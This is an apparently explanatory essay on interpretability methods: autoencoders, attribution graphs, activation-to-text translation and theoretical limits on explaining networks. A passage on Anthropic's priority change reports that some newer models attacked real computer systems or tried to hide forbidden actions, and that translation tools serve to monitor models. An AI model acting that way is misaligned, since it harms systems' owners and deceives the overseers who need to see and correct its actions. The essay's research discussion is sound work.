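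The penalty also makes the approximation slightly wrong. If one feature is present at strength 1 and the autoencoder gives it strength f, training minimises (1 − f)² + λ·f, and the best f is 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.1, that is 0.95. A larger λ produces descriptions with fewer features and bigger errors, so this is again a trade-off between complexity and fidelity. Some information is also lost entirely, because when all three features are present, both units are at 0 and the autoencoder cannot recover any of them.

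After training, researchers name each feature by looking at the inputs for which it is strongest. Many features match something people have a word for, but the autoencoder that finds them can make serious errors. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the effect of replacing the activations at a single layer of a language model with the output of one of the best autoencoders of that time. The model's predictions usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He warned that the usual scores hide this, because an autoencoder could miss half the features and barely change the model's average error.

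### Tracing one output

Someone who knows a network's features still has to find out how they work together. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic for drawing the steps that lead to one output. The paper calls this drawing an attribution graph.

Researchers first replace the layers of ordinary units with a transcoder. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer, whereas a sparse autoencoder only rebuilds activations from themselves. It is trained to minimise squared error plus a penalty for active features. For the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers trained transcoders with up to 30 million features. The transcoder and the unchanged attention layers together form a replacement model.

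The replacement model is not a very faithful substitute for the original. In tests on a smaller language model, the two agreed on the most likely next token in only 50% of cases. The tests included only cases that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which left out the easiest ones. Ameisen and colleagues therefore make a separate version for each prompt, the text given to the model. At each layer they add the difference between what the original computed and what the transcoder predicted. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token copies from each of the others, at their values from the original run. The outputs then match exactly, but only because these corrections force them to.

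The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which show how much the missing parts contributed to later steps but not where those contributions came from. Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate away from it. The gradient explanation described earlier is the simplest approximation of this kind. A graph can match the network exactly on one prompt and still get the mechanism wrong. Ameisen and colleagues check for this by changing features in the original model and seeing whether the effects match the graph.

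The other nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the possible outputs. A connection from one feature to another has the strength

(activation of the source) × (weight from source to target)

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the connections into a feature add up exactly to the total that determines how active it is. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. A program prunes the graph, keeping the nodes and connections that affect the output most. This typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections remain, so researchers combine similar features by hand and draw a simplified diagram.

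One example is how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. The diagram of this computation shows several parallel paths. On one path, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates features for sums that end in 5. On other paths, features for the rough size of the two numbers lead to a feature for sums of around 92. The last step combines these results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. At school, children instead learn to add the last digits, carry the one, and then add the tens.

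The feature for the pair "6 and 9" may look like an unnecessary detour, but Ameisen and colleagues prove that some intermediate step is needed. Before the non-linear function is applied, a feature's total is a sum of one part that depends on the first number and one that depends on the second, plus a constant. If T(a, b) is that total, then

T(1, 4) + T(2, 3) = T(1, 3) + T(2, 4)

A feature for "the sum is 5" would need both totals on the left to be positive. At least one total on the right would then also be positive, so the feature would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. For the same reason, a single unit cannot compute "exactly one input is on". If it responds to (1,0) and (0,1), it must also respond to (0,0) or (1,1).

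Ameisen and colleagues tested the diagram by reversing the sign of the features for "ends in 6" inside the model. The model then answered 98, which has the correct tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By that logic, reversing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The experiment confirms that the last digit has a separate path, but does not fully explain what that path does.

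Jack Lindsey and colleagues apply the method to many other prompts in a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Besides the error nodes and the pruned parts, the graphs leave out why attention moves information from one token to another. When the model had to complete an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acted mainly through the attention patterns, which they had held fixed.

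Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain attention in terms of features, which earlier graphs had not done. Gao and colleagues say the resulting explanations are usually not simple, because the computation is spread over many attention heads.

### One graph per prompt

An attribution graph explains how a model produced its output for a single prompt. The graph for 36 + 59 may suggest how the model adds other numbers, but only further tests can show how far the pattern extends. So researchers who look inside the network still have to choose between a simple explanation and a general one.

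Researchers have made some progress because the features are the same in every graph, so once they have named a feature "ends in 6", they can reuse the name wherever that feature is active. Features come from the network's own activations and can supply words like "count", which made the six-out-of-ten classifier easy to describe.

The connections are harder to generalise. Ameisen and colleagues tried to describe them for all prompts, using the weights between features, which do not depend on the prompt. But millions of features share the same channels, so almost every feature has some connection to every other, including features that are never active together. For a feature that makes the model name a game, many of the strongest connections were to features unrelated to games.

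They got better results by adjusting each weight V for how often and how strongly the two features are active together. If a is the activation of the source and b that of the target,

adjusted weight = V · average(a·b) / average(b)

This is 0 for two features that are never active together, so the adjustment removes most of the irrelevant connections. But the averages depend on which texts the researchers include. The adjusted weights describe what usually matters in those texts, and could miss a connection that matters only in a rare case. Ameisen and colleagues add that the adjustment also makes some very small weights important.

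Their other remedy was to restrict the texts to two-digit additions and study only the features active in those texts. This worked well for the same reason that Poyiadzi and colleagues could describe the half-moons boundary more simply inside a smaller circle.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* describes a way to trace circuits from a single run of the original model. This avoids the errors a replacement model introduces, but as the title indicates, each circuit is still specific to one prompt.

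### Units that may already be readable

The extra networks may also be unnecessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers can study units directly, without first separating them into features. He worked on the original circuits research with Olah, and now thinks they misread some of their evidence. In 2019 they found a car feature that seemed to be spread across several dog units, and took this as a sign of superposition. Cammarata says that no later part of the network recovers the car feature from those units, and that it was therefore not stored there.

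He also retrained InceptionV1 with more modern connections between its layers, keeping its size and training data the same. In the new version, 99 to 100% of the units in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. In Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of units have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained, counting each unit's positive and negative activations separately. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had put the share of interpretable units at only about 1.7%, by its most generous measure.

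Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single job. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence that units are rarely active, easy to describe briefly, and predictable. According to a summary in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), removing the weakest 92% of activations in one type of language model increased its error by only 2.9%. The commentator points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether this holds for their unpublished designs, but expects at least part of it to.

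If Cammarata is right, a trained network does have units that are something like the headings of an encyclopedia, and people can read them without the errors that an autoencoder introduces. But Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million of these units. Reading one short description every five seconds, day and night, would take a person about three months, and they would still have to learn how the units act on one another.

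### From full explanation to practical tools

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) surveys the unsolved problems in working out the mechanisms inside networks. More than twenty researchers from companies, universities and non-profit groups wrote it. They concluded that the methods needed both conceptual and practical improvement, and that it was unclear how best to apply them to particular goals. Since then, two of the leading teams have changed their aims.

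In December 2025, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team at Google DeepMind had turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems it could help solve directly, and would use experiments to measure progress. Earlier that year, the team had found that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests. The team's leader, Neel Nanda, says in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that one influence on him was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested. That work had to answer one question about the model, which did not require a full account of how the model operates.

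A newer approach is to translate activations into ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of a language model. One turns a list of activations h into a short text z, and the other tries to rebuild h from the text alone. Training minimises the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

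where R(z) is the rebuilt list. This is like a sparse autoencoder with a piece of writing in the middle, where the autoencoder has a list of feature strengths. Before this training, both copies practise on summaries of texts, because otherwise the explanations come out as nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score the result on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activations and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The practice alone gets to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the full training to between 0.6 and 0.8.

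In one of their tests, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written any of the next, the translation of its activations already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the translation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house". They then converted the original and edited versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own. This worked about half the time, and the new line most often ended in "mouse" or "house". This is good evidence that the translation had captured something the model was using.

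The text can also be wrong. If a passage is about a royal dynasty, the translation may mention a king who does not appear in it. The training objective rewards sentences that help to rebuild the activations, whether or not they are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust themes that recur over several tokens more than details, and check their findings by other means. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the translations suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in another language. An explanation like this can be useful even if some of its details are invented, because an engineer can look for the fault in the training data herself.

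Each translation covers one token at one layer, so it is even narrower than an attribution graph. It also describes what the activations contain, but not how the network computed them. A related tool, the Jacobian lens, lists the concepts present at a layer and uses the same linear formula for every input. It gets the formula by averaging gradients over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some of these positions mostly add noise. They got clearer readings by sorting the activations into groups, fitting a formula to each, and largely discarding the groups that gave poor results. They present this as an early finding.

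Anthropic's team followed DeepMind's in changing its priorities. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had long aimed mainly to understand networks' mechanisms fully, by breaking networks into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help with AI safety within about 18 months, and on describing models at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is going well. Anthropic already uses such translation tools to monitor its models, though Lindsey does not consider the tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

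But difficulty is only part of the reason. Lindsey also writes that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and that some have attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. His team needs to find out quickly why a model did something, and a partial explanation may be enough for that. A team can put off the search for a full explanation because other work is more urgent, without concluding that it is hopeless. Cammarata published his much more optimistic view in the same year.

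## Whether mathematical limits on explanation apply to trained networks

Lillicrap and Kording suggested looking for a proof that some networks have no short description. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, offers several theorems of this kind and concludes that some AI laws require something mathematically impossible. If the theorems apply as widely as Rao thinks, simple explanations of complex networks must be inaccurate, however much the methods improve.

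### An explanation as a shorter program

Rao treats a model as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a surrogate, a second function g that imitates f. The complexity of an explanation, K(g), is its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes g. Lemeire and Buijsman used the same measure to test new words. Rao counts g as understandable to people if K(g) is at most some number k, which represents how much a person can take in.

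The central theorem is that if K(g) is smaller than K(f), the two functions differ on at least one input. If g and f agreed on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f. Then K(f) could not be larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

The theorem is correct and applies to every trained network. But it nearly restates the definition of K(f), because if K(f) is the length of the shortest exact description, anything shorter cannot be exact. The theorem does not show how long that description is for a particular network. For example, the classifier that answers "yes" when at least six of ten variables are on has a very short one.

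### How much error follows

A disagreement on one input may not matter. For example, suppose a classifier with 1,000 on/off variables answers "yes" when at least half of them are on, except on a million randomly chosen inputs, where it gives the opposite answer. Listing the exceptions takes nearly a billion bits, so the rule without them is nearly a billion bits simpler than the classifier, but it is wrong on fewer than one input in 10²⁹⁵.

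Rao also derives a minimum for the largest error, equal to the smallest possible difference between two outputs. For yes/no answers, this minimum is again one wrong answer. For a credit score that can take any value in a range, two scores can be arbitrarily close, so the minimum is zero.

People who use a surrogate usually care more about its average error on the inputs that occur. Rao argues that a simpler function must have some average error too. For yes/no answers, this is true if every possible input sometimes occurs, though the error can be as tiny as in the last example. It may not be true if some inputs never occur. Suppose a classifier has ten on/off variables and answers "yes" whenever variable 1 is on. Coin tosses decided its answers for the 512 inputs where variable 1 is off, so an exact description normally needs about 512 bits for those answers alone. If variable 1 is on for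 every applicant, "always yes" is far simpler and never wrong about any of them.

Rao's proof is meant to exclude such cases. It starts from a simpler function that is right wherever it matters and adds the information needed to correct it everywhere else. Together, these should give an impossibly short description of the original function. But the correction here takes about 512 bits, as much as the simpler function saved, so there is no contradiction.

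This gap in the proof matters for trained networks because almost none of their possible inputs ever occur. An image classifier labels every possible arrangement of pixels, and nearly all of these arrangements look like static on a screen. Its labels for static may be too complicated to explain, but an explanation can leave them out if the classifier is only used on photographs.

Rao's result for random functions is more threatening. Suppose a coin toss decides the answer for each of the 2ⁿ combinations of values of n on/off variables. Rao's proof shows that any program shorter than about 18% of the full table of answers almost certainly gets at least a quarter of them wrong, so random functions are a case in which every simple explanation is badly wrong. Rao states the result for any program even slightly shorter than the table, but that is false. A program could store three quarters of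 the answers and say "yes" to the rest, and it would get only about an eighth of them wrong.

Large networks cannot behave like typical random functions across all their inputs. AlexNet's 60 million weights, at 32 bits each, take up fewer than 2³¹ bits. The output table for a function of 31 or more on/off variables has at least 2³¹ bits, and a typical random function has no description much shorter than its table, so no network of AlexNet's size could compute one. A network can still memorise random answers for some of its training examples, and no short rule will reproduce those.

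Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. The proof wrongly assumes that the minimum error grows as networks become more complex. The minimum is the smallest difference between two outputs, which complexity does not affect. A short explanation with a small average error is therefore not impossible in general, although nobody can promise that every network has one. Rao also advises regulators to specify which inputs an explanation has to cover, how complex it may be, and how much error they will accept. This advice does not depend on the flawed assumption.

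### Explanations of a small region

Rao also argues that an explanation of a model near one input can be much shorter than an explanation of the whole model. Rao considers models whose output changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. One can describe such a model by dividing the input space into a grid and recording one output for each cell. With ten cells along each side, the grid has 100 cells for two input variables and 10 billion for ten.

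The grid shows that a description of a certain length is enough, but not that a shorter one would fail. Rao claims a matching lower limit for every such model, but a model that always outputs 0 meets the condition and takes one line to describe. A large number of input variables therefore does not by itself make a long explanation necessary. Another of Rao's results supports this conclusion. If inputs with 1,000 variables all lie on a ten-dimensional surface, a grid of the same fineness needs roughly 10 billion cells instead of 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

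For a region of radius r around one input, Rao claims that the length of the explanation grows only with the logarithm of L·r/δ, where δ is the error the reader will tolerate. This is true if L·r is no more than δ, because the output then changes by at most δ within the region and a single number describes it. With L = 2 and δ = 0.1, the radius can be at most 0.05. But an explanation such as "the output is about 0.7 around here" only repeats the output. For larger regions, Rao splits the region into small balls and writes that the program need not list an output for each ball. But the program still needs those outputs, and the proof doesn't count the space required to store them. The theorem therefore guarantees a short local explanation only where the output barely changes. The half-moons experiments are better evidence that a network's behaviour gets simpler near one input.

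### A short program that nobody can read

Rao's theorems are about understanding only if a function with a short program is easy to understand. Rao states this assumption explicitly, writing that Kolmogorov complexity corresponds to the least mental effort needed to understand a function. Networks that learn Go by playing against themselves are a counterexample, because they can be specified by a short program but are hard to understand. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and the rules of the game and learned without any human games, so the rules, the training program and a seed are enough to specify it. The seed is a short number that determines all the program's "random" choices, so running the program again with the same seed regenerates every weight.

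Suppose the whole package comes to a million characters, or 8 million bits. A network with 20 million weights of 32 bits each takes up 640 million bits, so its Kolmogorov complexity is at most an eightieth of the size of its file. If the same program trained a network a hundred times larger, this upper limit would barely change. Nobody can read either network, although by Rao's measure both are simpler than a telephone directory with a million entries, which anyone can use.

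Engineers often cannot repeat a large training run exactly, because many machines share the work and small differences in timing change how numbers are rounded. They could make the run repeatable by fixing the order of the calculations, which would slow training, but the resulting network would be no easier to read.

The measure fails here because it ignores how long a program takes to run. Someone who reads the training program learns how the network was made. To learn how the network judges a position, they would first have to do an enormous amount of calculation, which would only give them the same unreadable weights.

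This weakens Lillicrap and Kording's argument that a network that plays Go well must contain something roughly as complicated as Go. Perfect play has a very short program: follow every possible continuation to the end and pick a move with the best guaranteed result. The program is useless only because no computer could finish running it. Go seems to lack a description that is both short and quick to use, but theorems about shortest programs provide no evidence about whether one exists.

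Their example of everyday objects is more convincing, because a network can only get facts about balloons from its training data. Any complete description of the network has to include what it learned from that data. Networks trained on photographs or text could therefore plausibly be incompressible in Rao's sense, but this is implausible for a network that taught itself Go.

### What an explanation rules out

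*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) examines what a reader can conclude about other inputs from an explanation of one output, which avoids the problem of measuring simplicity. The reader starts with a set of functions that the model might be, such as all decision trees. Learning the model's output for one input rules out every function that gives a different output for that input, and learning the explanation may rule out more.

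An explanation is informative if it narrows down the model's behaviour more than the output alone does. Günther and colleagues define this exactly by drawing some inputs at random and considering every pattern of outputs they could have under the functions the reader hasn't ruled out. The explanation is informative if knowing it has some chance of reducing the number of possible patterns. An explanation that only repeats the output is perfectly faithful but uninformative. A gradient is highly informative if the reader knows that the model is a weighted sum.

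The gradient is worthless by this standard if the reader knows only that the model is smooth. Take a model with one input variable whose slope at x0 is 5, and let g be any smooth function with the right output at x0 but a slope of −5 there. Now add this ripple to g:

0.001 · sin(10,000 · (x − x0))

The ripple changes no output by more than 0.001, but it adds 0.001 · 10,000 = 10 to the slope at x0, raising it to 5. The ripple can also fade to zero before it reaches any of the randomly drawn inputs, leaving g's outputs for them unchanged. The altered function then fits everything the reader has learned, so every pattern of outputs that was possible before the reader knew the slope is still possible afterwards.

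The trick depends on a slope that changes extremely fast, by up to 100,000 per unit of distance. If the reader knows that the slope can change by at most β per unit, then

|f(x) − f(x0) − 5 · (x − x0)| ≤ (β/2) · (x − x0)²

With β = 2, moving a distance t to the right raises the output by at least 5t − t², so the output is certain to be higher for any t below 5. With β = 10,000, this is certain only for t below 0.001. A reader who knows the limit on curvature can therefore work out how far the explanation is sure to hold. A limit on the slope alone is not enough, because a slope limited to between −10 and 10 can still change from 10 to −10 over a very short distance.

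Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other methods. The trees in the table are decision trees.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the reader knows the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any smooth function | a smooth function with limited slope and curvature |
| SHAP | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with some exceptions | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
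| Anchor with no exceptions | none of the classes they tested | a tree of any depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth |
| Nearest counterfactual | none of the classes they tested | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

The result for SHAP is surprising because SHAP averages the model's outputs over many altered inputs. But apart from the model's overall average, SHAP's values depend only on inputs that share at least one exact value with x0. If the variables are continuous, a randomly drawn input almost never shares one. A deep enough tree can put each drawn input in its own tiny box, give it any output, and adjust outputs elsewhere to keep the overall average the same. This proof does not carry over to ten on/off variables, where only one input in 1,024 shares no value with x0.

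The nearest counterfactual does better because it rules out approval for a whole region of applications. If raising the applicant's income to £45,000 is the smallest change that would get a loan approved, every application closer to the original would also be refused. But the usual search methods find a close counterfactual without proving that none is closer, so the applicant cannot be sure that all those applications would be refused.

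The uninformative methods stay uninformative for any finite number of explained inputs if the anchors do not overlap, because a sufficiently flexible function can satisfy each explanation in a tiny part of the space.

"Uninformative" is a stronger word than the definition justifies. Günther and colleagues count only what a reader can rule out with certainty, and leave very probable conclusions to later work. An anchor that is right 97% of the time therefore counts as uninformative, because the inputs the reader draws could be the exceptions. But if the reader draws one input covered by the anchor, there is a 97% chance that it gets the same output, which is useful to know. A reader can also learn the model's average output from SHAP values.

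A model can have a simple explanation even when its gradient is uninformative. One of the paper's examples is a straight line with tiny wiggles. The gradient at a point may reflect only a wiggle, but the line is a short description that is almost exactly right for every input. A surrogate fitted over a wider region would recover the line.

They conjecture that only a simple model can have useful local explanations for all its inputs. Their theorems support a narrower claim, since anchors without exceptions and nearest counterfactuals are informative even for arbitrarily deep decision trees. The theorems also concern what a reader knows about a model, whereas a given trained network is a single function that may be quite smooth. Its gradient could then be a good guide to nearby inputs, but the reader could not tell this from the gradient alone.

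Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient becomes informative if it comes with an additional guarantee, consisting of a radius and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within it. For networks of ReLU units, whose slopes jump at the borders between regions, the natural guarantee would specify where the nearest borders are. For an anchor, it would be a proof that the anchor has no exceptions. Someone has to establish these guarantees, however, and checking an anchor for exceptions can mean trying every input it covers.

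### Short explanations with a guarantee

Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, show that a program can find short, fairly precise explanations for a large class of models that take on/off variables and output yes or no. A certificate for an input is a set of variables whose values in that input almost determine the output, so it is a kind of anchor. They measure a model's complexity by finding the smallest certificate without exceptions for each input and averaging the sizes. For the six-out-of-ten classifier, certifying a "yes" requires six variables that are on and certifying a "no" requires five that are off, which gives an average of 5.4. For parity of ten variables, the average is 10.

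The program finds a certificate of the required precision for all but a small share of inputs. The guaranteed limit on the certificate's size depends on the model's average certificate size, the precision and the share of inputs on which the program may fail, but not on the number of input variables. A model with a million variables can therefore have short explanations for most inputs, so more variables do not always mean longer explanations.

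The guarantee is numerically weak. With an average of 5.4, an error of 10% and failure on 10% of inputs, the formulas in the proof allow certificates of around 10⁶¹ variables, ignoring unknown constants. Real certificates could be far smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee this. It also assumes that all inputs are equally common, which is seldom true of real data.

The way the program chooses variables solves a problem with anchors. If a model computes the parity of two variables among many, no single condition improves precision, so Ribeiro and colleagues' search may add every irrelevant variable before it finds the right two. Blanc and colleagues instead measure how sensitive the output is to noise. If each variable has a 10% chance of getting a new random value, this model's output changes 9.5% of the time. Fixing one of the two relevant variables reduces this to 5%, while fixing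 an irrelevant one leaves it at 9.5%. The program can therefore identify one relevant variable before it has found the other.

All the certificates come from one decision tree that imitates the whole model, so explanations of different outputs are consistent with one another. The tree may be far too big to write down, but the program only works out the path that a given input takes. A tree with 30 levels can have over a billion endpoints, but each path has only 30 conditions. A reader can compare two inputs by seeing where their paths separate. Each path still covers few inputs, because every on/off condition halves the share it covers, and after 30 conditions that share is less than one in a billion.

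The result depends on allowing the program to fail on some inputs. Blanc and colleagues cite a proof that, unless P = NP, no fast program can always come close to finding the smallest certificate of a given precision. Requiring perfect precision can also make a certificate much longer, since a single variable may settle the output 99% of the time even when the only certificate without exceptions lists every variable.

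Li, Nagarajan and colleagues found in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (2020) that an explanation can also be too narrow to be accurate. Their result concerns methods that fit local surrogates to a limited set of real examples, reusing the same set for every explanation and giving more weight to nearby examples. LIME, by contrast, can generate as many altered copies of an input as it needs. When the neighbourhood is narrow, it contains few real examples, and a surrogate fitted to them may overfit.

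They prove that the average error of the surrogates on new inputs is at most

(error on the m examples used) + (a constant) · ρ · R · ln m

R measures how flexible the surrogates are and is roughly 1/√m for linear ones, where m is the number of examples. ρ measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap, and ranges from 1 if they all coincide to √m if they are completely separate. With 10,000 examples, ρ · R is 0.01 if the neighbourhoods coincide and 1 if they are separate. If each neighbourhood contains about 1% of the data, ρ is about 10 and the product is 0.1. In this simple setting, the product is one divided by the square root of the number of examples in a neighbourhood.

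Widening the neighbourhoods reduces this term but makes it harder for a simple surrogate to fit the examples. In tests with neural networks on several small datasets, the surrogate's error on the examples used to fit it rose steadily as neighbourhoods widened, while its error on new inputs fell over part of the range. Poyiadzi and colleagues found that smaller regions allow better surrogates, but they could sample as many points as they needed. When real cases are limited, an intermediate width works best.

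Li and colleagues also prove that a model generalises well if it fits its training data and simple surrogates imitate it accurately over wide neighbourhoods. The converse does not follow, so a network without such surrogates may still be accurate on new data. Both results hold only on average and guarantee nothing about any single explanation. They are also useless for photographs, which have so many input variables that the usual neighbourhoods hardly overlap.

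### Proofs about small transformers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy on trained networks. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network had one attention head and no layers of ordinary units. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the about 16.8 million possible inputs.

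Gross and colleagues first worked out how the networks do this. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4. For the numbers 12, 50, 49 and 20, about 77% of the attention goes to 50 and nearly all the rest to 49, so the head mostly copies 50.

They then used this explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for each network over all inputs. Coverage is therefore complete in every proof, and what varies is how much calculation the proof takes and how close the guaranteed accuracy comes to the true one. They tried 102 ways of building a proof, including these three:

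| Proof | Calculation steps | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the structure of the attention head | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof has far fewer cases to check because of a property of attention. If the network is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on every input that mixes those numbers. The proof therefore checks only combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other. The third proof avoids checking even these combinations by relying on the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of each number.

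Wherever the explanation leaves something out, Gross and colleagues have to assume that the missing part reduces accuracy as much as possible, so the guarantee drops to 70% even though the networks are as accurate as before. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. Gross and colleagues take this as evidence that such proofs can measure how faithful an explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also uses proofs this way, scoring an explanation's accuracy by the guarantee and its simplicity by how much computation the proof takes.

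Two things prevented shorter proofs. First, Gross and colleagues could not find a quick way to check the copying step without multiplying out its weights, partly because they did not know in enough detail how the weights carry it out. Second, small errors accumulated. The attention pattern is the product of several tables of weights, and a simple approximation of that product is very accurate. To save steps, they tried approximating each table separately. Each error was small, but in the worst case the combined error could be far larger than the actual one, which made the guarantee worthless.

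For example, suppose you add 100 numbers, each too high or too low by 1 at random. The total is usually off by about 10, but it could be off by 100. A proof has to allow for an error of 100 unless someone can show why the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why they do. If so, a network may have a simple and almost correct explanation that nobody can turn into a short proof.

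Their measure of simplicity suits the Go network better than Rao's does, because it counts calculation steps and not just the length of a program. It still does not measure what a person can follow. Nobody could check 2 million steps by hand, although the explanation behind them fits in two sentences. Someone may also yet find a better proof, so the figures are not fixed limits. One algebraic trick raised the guarantee of the shortest proof in the table from 35% to 70% with about the same number of steps.

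According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), later researchers proved useful guarantees for transformers trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around like hours on a clock) and on more general algebraic operations. More detailed explanations again gave better guarantees. People have had to write all these proofs by hand, which is the main obstacle to applying the method to larger networks.

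## How far an explanation of one output carries to other inputs

Gross and colleagues could prove how widely their explanations applied only because their networks were tiny. With larger networks, researchers have to test explanations on new inputs. They have asked people to predict a model's next outputs from an explanation, checked language models' accounts of their own answers, and run circuits on inputs that weren't used to find them. A prediction may fail because the explanation was too narrow, the reader applied it too broadly, or the network handles the new input by a different mechanism.

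### People predicting a model

Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with LIME in a study of 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. Each student looked at ten of a model's outputs, on data about incomes or re-arrests, and tried to predict its output for ten new people. The student then predicted ten more outputs after reading one explanation, and another ten after reading a second. Students were to predict only when very confident, and otherwise to choose "I don't know".

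The study recorded how often students made a prediction and how often those predictions were right. Multiplying the two averages shows roughly what happened in every 100 income cases:

| What the student had read | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 44 | 36 | 20 |
| One LIME explanation | 61 | 28 | 11 |
| One anchor | 43 | 0 | 57 |
| Two LIME explanations | 71 | 8 | 21 |
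| Two anchors | 54 | 8 | 38 |

A single anchor eliminated wrong predictions, because students stopped guessing about people the rule did not cover, but it did not increase the number of correct ones. A single LIME explanation led to more correct predictions, but also to 28 wrong ones that the students felt sure of.

Ribeiro and colleagues care most about people's wrong predictions, because someone who is confidently mistaken about a model can hardly claim to understand it. Predictions were more often right with anchors than with LIME explanations, though not on every dataset. On the re-arrest data, the share of predictions that were right fell from 98% to 73% after a second LIME explanation, but stayed above 95% with anchors. Students also predicted how a model would answer questions about a photograph. For one photograph, 61.5% of their predictions were right with no explanation, 57.5% with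 a LIME explanation and 93% with an anchor.

After reading a single anchor, students felt able to predict 43% of the income cases, but in the simulations on the same data the average anchor covered at most 11%. Either the anchors in the study covered unusually many cases, or the students were also relying on the ten examples they had seen at the start.

LIME's explanations cover more inputs than anchors partly because they are less precise. Ribeiro and colleagues simulated a reader who applies LIME's explanation of one neural network output to every other case. This reader was right 80% of the time on incomes, 66% on re-arrests and 77% on loans. The researchers then let the simulated reader abstain when the surrogate's answer was not clear-cut enough, and set the threshold so that LIME was as precise as anchors. LIME's coverage fell from all cases to 17%, 1.5% and 5%, compared with 8%, 1%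 and 17% for anchors. At the same precision, neither method covered more cases in all three tasks. A real reader could not have set the threshold, because the right value varied between 67% and 91% and finding it required knowing the answers.

Students of machine learning are better prepared than most people to understand such explanations. To study ordinary people, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, asked 45 adults to imagine that they had diabetes and used a program that recommended a higher or lower dose of insulin. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand and invented the program, which followed six simple conditions, such as a lower dose for anyone planning more than one alcoholic drink and a higher dose for anyone who had slept less than six hours. One group read a rule with each piece of advice, another read two similar past cases, one with the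 same advice and one with the opposite advice, and a third got no explanation. After 18 situations, everyone had to predict the program's advice in 30 new ones without any help and name the factor that would decide it.

The people who had read rules were much better at naming the deciding factor, and they felt they understood the program better than people who had read nothing. But neither they nor the people who had read examples were significantly better at predicting its advice. With about 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement.

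Van der Waa and colleagues attribute the result to explanations that each cover one decision and leave out the reasons behind it. Buijsman takes this to support his view that such narrow rules are shallow explanations. The participants surely contributed too. The advice came from a program with only six conditions, not a complicated network, so anyone who had collected the rules from 18 explanations could probably have reconstructed the whole program. Nobody had told the participants to pay attention to the explanations or warned them of a test, and people who use such a program at home would not expect a test either.

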